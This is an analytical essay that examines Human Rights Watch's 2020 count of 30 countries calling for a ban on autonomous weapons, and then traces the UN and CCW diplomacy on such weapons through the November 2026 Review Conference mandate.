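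A ban on use alone would still have some value because it would make attacks with such weapons illegal. But armies could build and store the weapons, and the ban would then have to hold during a war, when they would be most tempted to break it. Human Rights Watch mentioned this limit in the survey and the press release, so it didn't mislead anyone who read the list. The limit is lost when someone repeats only the total, as Smith did. Without China, the total is 29 and includes none of the six heavy investors.

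#### Bolivia

Bolivia called for a ban in April 2015, at the only CCW meeting on killer robots it attended between 2014 and 2019. Wareham described this as its "first and only comment" on the subject, citing the Campaign's own report of the meeting. In the survey she wrote that 30 countries "have called" for a ban since 2013, which is true of Bolivia. The press release instead referred to 30 countries that "explicitly seek" a ban, but one remark from 2015 can't establish that Bolivia still sought one in 2020.

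#### Colombia and Zambia

Wareham counted Colombia but not Zambia, and their entries give no reason for the difference. Zambia told the Geneva talks in April 2016 that existing law was inadequate and that "a ban must be on the table". In November 2017 it called for negotiations on a new treaty. According to its entry, Colombia called in April 2018 for a treaty "to retain meaningful human control over the use of force". The entry's only mention of a ban concerns former president Juan Manuel Santos, who had endorsed a declaration by Nobel Peace laureates.

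Leaving Zambia out of the count is defensible, because putting a ban "on the table" is not quite the same as calling for one. Leaving it out while counting Colombia is harder to defend. Going by the entries alone, Colombia's position looks much like those of Luxembourg and Sri Lanka, which Wareham also left out, though Colombia may have used stronger words than she reported.

#### Germany

Germany is not among the 30, despite its foreign minister's call for a ban. Lewis included statements by anyone who appeared able to speak for a state, and a foreign minister plainly meets that test. Wareham instead gave more weight to German officials' refusal to support treaty negotiations. That seems right, because a country that won't negotiate a treaty does little to help bring one about. The Campaign treated Belgium similarly. In its November brief, it quoted the new Belgian government's September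 2020 declaration that it was "aiming for an international ban", but still counted 30.

The count could be as low as 28 if China and Colombia are left out, or as high as 32 if Germany and Zambia are added, so the published figure of 30 is fair. The doubtful cases matter more for what the figure means, because China's and Austria's calls for a ban each add one to the total, although Austria wanted far more.

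### What the ban would cover

Countries also defined the weapons differently, so a ban could cover many weapons or almost none. The table applies four definitions from the survey to two existing weapons. One is a ship's gun that shoots down missiles while its crew watches and can stop it. The other is an artillery round that releases munitions that search for vehicles and cannot be called off.

| Country | Weapons in its definition | Ship's gun | Artillery round |
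|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Any that can select and engage targets without human intervention | Probably covered | Covered |
| France | Those with no human supervision once activated | Not covered | Covered, if read literally |
| Greece | Those that nobody can stop after launch and that can learn | Not covered | Not covered |
| Netherlands | Those that can change their own goals or pre-programmed limits | Not covered | Not covered |

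None of these four countries was among the 30. Estonia had the broadest definition and was "unpersuaded" that a new treaty was needed. Those positions are consistent, since a ban on everything in its definition would cover weapons that navies already rely on. France defined the weapons more narrowly but still rejected a ban on them, so a narrow definition evidently isn't enough to make a government want a ban.

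The same problem affects the countries that did call for a ban. The Holy See described the weapons as able to identify, select and act against a target "without human supervision", while Austria wanted to ban those not under meaningful human control. A guard who watches automated attacks on a screen and could in theory stop them is supervising, but whether he has meaningful control depends on how much time and information he has. A treaty that used the Holy See's wording might therefore permit a weapon that Austria's would ban. Ireland and Switzerland also raised the question of whether a weapon has to be lethal to count. Ireland was worried about uses outside war, such as policing.

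Governments meant different things by a ban. Human Rights Watch largely avoided this difficulty by applying its own definition, based on meaningful human control, to every country. This makes the countries' positions comparable, but it also makes the countries look more united than they were.

### Can an advocate keep the count?

It is reasonable to suspect that the count was inflated. Wareham decided which countries qualified, and she also coordinated the Campaign, which wanted a high number. All four reviewers credited by Human Rights Watch worked there. But someone intent on a large number would have counted Germany, Zambia and perhaps the whole Non-Aligned Movement, and Wareham did not.

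Readers can also check most of Wareham's work. Every entry has at least one footnote. For the 30 calls for a ban, she cited 13 government texts and 12 UN recordings, so readers can check what was said in 25 cases. For the other five, she cited the Campaign's reports (Algeria and Bolivia) and Human Rights Watch's notes (Namibia and Peru), and gave no footnote for Palestine's call. Readers may still be able to check Algeria's, since Lewis links to a French text of an Algerian statement from the same April 2016 meeting.

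The footnotes contain a number of slips:

- Germany: the note for the foreign minister's call for a ban leads to a document from coalition talks between German parties.
- Nicaragua: the text dates its call for a ban to April 2016, but the note cites a recording from that December.
- Luxembourg: the text dates its call for a treaty to March 2019, but the note cites a statement from August.
- Iran: the note names Indonesia as the speaker.
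- New Zealand: the note dates a quotation from its disarmament minister to 2017, but Peace Movement Aotearoa dates the same words to a letter of April 2019.

None of these problems affects which countries are among the 30. The mistaken "two-thirds" in the key findings (the true share was 88%) made the surveyed countries look less involved in the CCW than they were, so it is hard to see as spin. The exaggeration is mostly in the press release, which far more people probably read.

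The footnotes are less helpful for countries outside the 30. Wareham usually gave no source for saying that a country, such as Burkina Faso, had never supported a ban. No single document can prove this, whereas a recording can prove that Jordan called for one. To check such a statement, a reader would have to go through seven years of UN speeches, some of which are recorded only in the Campaign's notes.

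## How countries' positions and the Geneva talks changed, 2020 to 2026

The expert group held its delayed session in September 2020, a month after the survey came out. Some governments were impatient with the eleven guiding principles. In *Areas of Alignment*, a follow-up report, Human Rights Watch (2021) quoted Sri Lanka as saying that the principles were neither intended nor sufficient to regulate the weapons. Algeria called them "not an end in themselves" and wanted a legal foundation for them.

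By June 2021 supporters of a treaty were proposing what it should contain. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic [IHRC] (2021) cited two joint papers from that month, one by Brazil, Chile and Mexico and the other by Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. According to the survey, neither the Philippines nor Sierra Leone had clearly asked for a treaty by 2020, and the survey did not cover Uruguay. By September Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine had joined the six countries that wrote the second paper in a "Group of 10", which wanted a new CCW protocol to ban fully autonomous weapons and any autonomous weapon that targets people.

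Human Rights Watch (2021) published *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* on 1 December 2021, twelve days before the Review Conference opened. It now wanted a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data, including the ship's gun and the artillery round. The treaty would ban weapons that lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and would set conditions on the rest. This is a better design than a simple ban, because a navy could keep its missile defences without its government having to deny that they are autonomous.

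In the same paper, Human Rights Watch wrote that "most CCW states parties" had called for a new binding instrument at the expert group's latest session. It cited at least 20 individual states and the Non-Aligned Movement. Twenty is about a sixth of the parties, so "most" depended on treating the movement's statement as the position of each member, as it had in the August 2020 press release.

India, Russia and the United States replied that existing law was sufficient. China, one of the 30 countries in the survey's count, took no clear position on that question. Portugal suggested compiling the existing law in a document without legal force. Portugal said this would not rule out a treaty, but several opponents of a treaty took up the idea as an alternative to one. The Philippines called it a "distraction".

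Human Rights Watch had urged governments to agree on a negotiating mandate at the Review Conference or, failing that, to negotiate elsewhere. The conference did not start negotiations, and the expert group continued to meet.

### The General Assembly votes

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution and countries outside the CCW, such as Egypt and Indonesia, can also vote. Its resolutions put political pressure on governments but cannot bind them. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

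A month earlier, the CCW's members had given the expert group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft much of what a treaty would contain without countries having to agree that the result would become a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2024) described the task as falling short of a mandate to negotiate.

The second resolution passed on 2 December 2024 with 166 votes in favour, 3 against (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) and 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). It led to a UN meeting on the subject in May 2025. The Assembly used the resolution to warn of an arms race and of the weapons spreading to armed groups, as Human Rights Watch (2024) reported. It also noted the UN secretary-general's repeated calls for a binding treaty, but did not make that call itself.

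The First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on these texts before the General Assembly does. It approved the 2024 text with 161 votes, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "extremely disappointing" because the text didn't launch negotiations. In 2025 the committee approved, with 156 votes, another resolution that only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots called this "extremely disappointing" too. A government could easily vote for either text without wanting a treaty, so these totals are a poor measure of support for one.

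### From counting bans to counting treaty supporters

Wareham stopped coordinating the Campaign in March 2021. That year the Campaign created a monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, which began its public work in 2022. According to Stop Killer Robots, the team tracks support for "a legally binding instrument". Wareham had instead counted calls for a ban. A binding instrument could ban some autonomous weapons and only regulate others.

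The table shows the main published counts. *The Political Landscape* (2025) gives the team's figures for April 2025, and Fleck's *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives those for January 2026. The figure of 76 comes from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

| Date | What the figure counts | Countries |
|---|---|---|
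| August 2020 | Had called for a ban | 30 |
| April 2025 | Support a binding instrument | 129 (12 opposed, 54 undecided) |
| January 2026 | Support a binding instrument | 127 (12 opposed, 53 undecided) |
| August 2026 | Support a binding instrument | 130 |
| September 2026 | Ready to negotiate from the expert group's text | 76 |

Fleck mistakenly described the 127 countries as supporting a ban, but the team was counting something broader. The apparent loss of two supporters between April 2025 and January 2026 probably doesn't mean that countries changed their positions, since the first set of figures covers 195 countries and the second only 192.

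The table's figure of 130 is better compared with 36 than with 30, because the Campaign's newer question would also have included the six countries, such as South Africa, that by 2020 had individually asked for binding rules but not for a ban.

Group statements also make the counts harder to compare. Wareham excluded them from her count of 30, but Automated Decision Research included joint and group statements in its count of 76, and may well have done so for the 130. In 2020, the Non-Aligned Movement had already called for a treaty, and a count that treated each of its members as a supporter could have exceeded 100. Much of the apparent growth may therefore come from differences in how supporters were counted.

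In January 2026 the team listed twelve countries as opponents: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Belarus, India and North Korea belong to the movement, so the team does not simply copy the movement's membership list.

The 130 is also a running total, like the Campaign's old list. Automated Decision Research describes it as the number of states that have expressed general support "since our monitoring began". In a 2024 collection of government submissions to the UN secretary-general, Stop Killer Robots warned that its short summaries could not convey the "full breadth and nuance" of each position. Sorting countries into three categories has the same limitation.

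Half of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's March 2026 session supported a binding instrument, compared with two-thirds of all countries. Of the other 13, 8 did not support one and 5 had not declared a position.

The count of 76 is more useful for judging the prospects of negotiations, because those countries had supported a particular next step. Forty-six had done so by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, when the African Group made a statement in favour, and four more joined in September by endorsing a statement that Brazil read out for 47 countries. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW. That is a majority of its 128 members, and in principle enough to force a negotiating conference under Article 8. In 2020 only 32 parties had individually asked for a ban or binding rules. Support did grow, but the group statements make the increase look larger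 than it was, and some of the 76 had not yet said that the instrument should be binding.

### The autumn of 2026

#### The expert group's report

The expert group began its last session on 31 August with a draft that the Dutch chair had been revising since 2024. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and urged the group to adopt all of it.

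The group adopted a weaker version in the early hours of 5 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, the report contains a "characterization" of the weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply.

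After Russia, the United States and some other countries insisted on cuts, the group removed references to the weapons' design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also limited the text to international humanitarian law, where the draft had referred to international law in general. That leaves out human rights law, which matters for the police uses that had worried Ireland.

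Human Rights Watch still thought the result was a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the 76 countries had endorsed versions discussed before the session ended, so their support doesn't prove they were satisfied with the cuts.

#### The October proposals and vote

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that his draft mandate still provided for negotiating a protocol.

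On 29 October the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had not voted against the milder resolution in December 2024, which three countries opposed. The total was only slightly higher than in the two previous years, but the text was much stronger because the earlier ones had not called for negotiations. It left the legal form open, since an "instrument" need not be a treaty.

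#### The Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda at the start. By the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story, put the number at around 100. The 98 appears to cover what countries said around the conference, whereas the Campaign's count of 130 supporters includes statements from earlier years, so the difference doesn't mean that 32 countries had changed their minds.

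*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so the detailed record again comes largely from one side. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark text in dispute. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the wording of the expert group's 2023 mandate.

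On Friday night the supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol, then accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

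The mandate agreed on 21 November is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. States have not decided whether the instrument will have legal force, and any one of them can still block a binding protocol. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be "half full or half empty". The Swiss foreign ministry was more positive, describing the result as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument that would regulate the weapons' use, in a statement reprinted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

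The ministry has a point, because the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself and has a deadline. But the Campaign had asked for a one-year negotiation of binding law, and the new mandate contains neither the word "negotiation" nor a commitment to binding law. An unnamed diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

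Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, though the news agencies reported that Russia was mainly responsible for weakening the final text. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's reporting. Løvold reported that both governments favoured open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Their basic position had barely changed since 2020.

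### Which countries moved

Several other governments did change their positions. The table compares their entries in the 2020 survey with what they did later.

| Country | In the 2020 survey | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Had not explicitly proposed new law | One of the seven proposing negotiations on a protocol |
| Ireland | Interested in regulation, had not proposed a treaty | One of the seven, and leader of a wider group of 50 |
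| New Zealand | Wanted to focus on using existing law | One of the seven |
| Norway | Undecided whether a new instrument was needed | Wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations" |
| France and Germany | Proposed a political declaration | Among the 50 calling for a strict negotiating mandate |
| United Kingdom | Saw no need for a treaty | Did not join the 50 |
| Belarus | "Flexible" about a treaty in 2014, but had not supported one | Voted against negotiations |

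The other four of the seven, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Panama, had been among the 30 countries calling for a ban. Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand were the new members of the group leading the push. Ireland and New Zealand had begun to change their positions by autumn 2021, when they and Austria, Brazil, Chile, Luxembourg and Mexico argued in a joint paper for limits on autonomy for ethical as well as legal reasons.

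If The Guardian's list of the 50 countries in the Irish-led group is right, France and Germany changed their positions considerably. In 2017 they proposed a text without legal force, while the group wanted a draft of a binding protocol by the end of 2027. Both also accepted the weaker November mandate, which needed every party's agreement to pass.

Of the three countries, Britain changed its position least. It was still on Automated Decision Research's list of opponents in January 2026, although it was not one of the five countries that voted against negotiations in October. It joined the consensus in November and so accepted work on an instrument whose legal form was undecided. Russia and the United States did the same, so this is weak evidence that Britain had come to support a treaty.

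### Did the survey have anything to do with it?

Some of these shifts began before the survey appeared, since Wareham had already recorded the Belgian parliament's support for a ban, Germany's coalition promises and Ireland's interest in regulation. The Campaign had also begun keeping a public count before the survey, and Automated Decision Research continued it.

The survey is more likely to have influenced New Zealand. About a year after Peace Movement Aotearoa used the survey to criticise the government, New Zealand signed the joint paper on ethical limits. The timing is consistent with influence, but it isn't enough to show that the survey changed the government's mind.

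According to the Campaign, the survey received its most significant media coverage in Germany and Britain. Six years later, Germany was asking for negotiations on a protocol but Britain was not, which suggests that the publicity was not decisive.

Events outside the talks gave governments a more obvious reason to reconsider. In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots wrote that armies were deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, including in Ukraine. The Associated Press reported in November that activists knew of some such cases but that widespread use had not begun.
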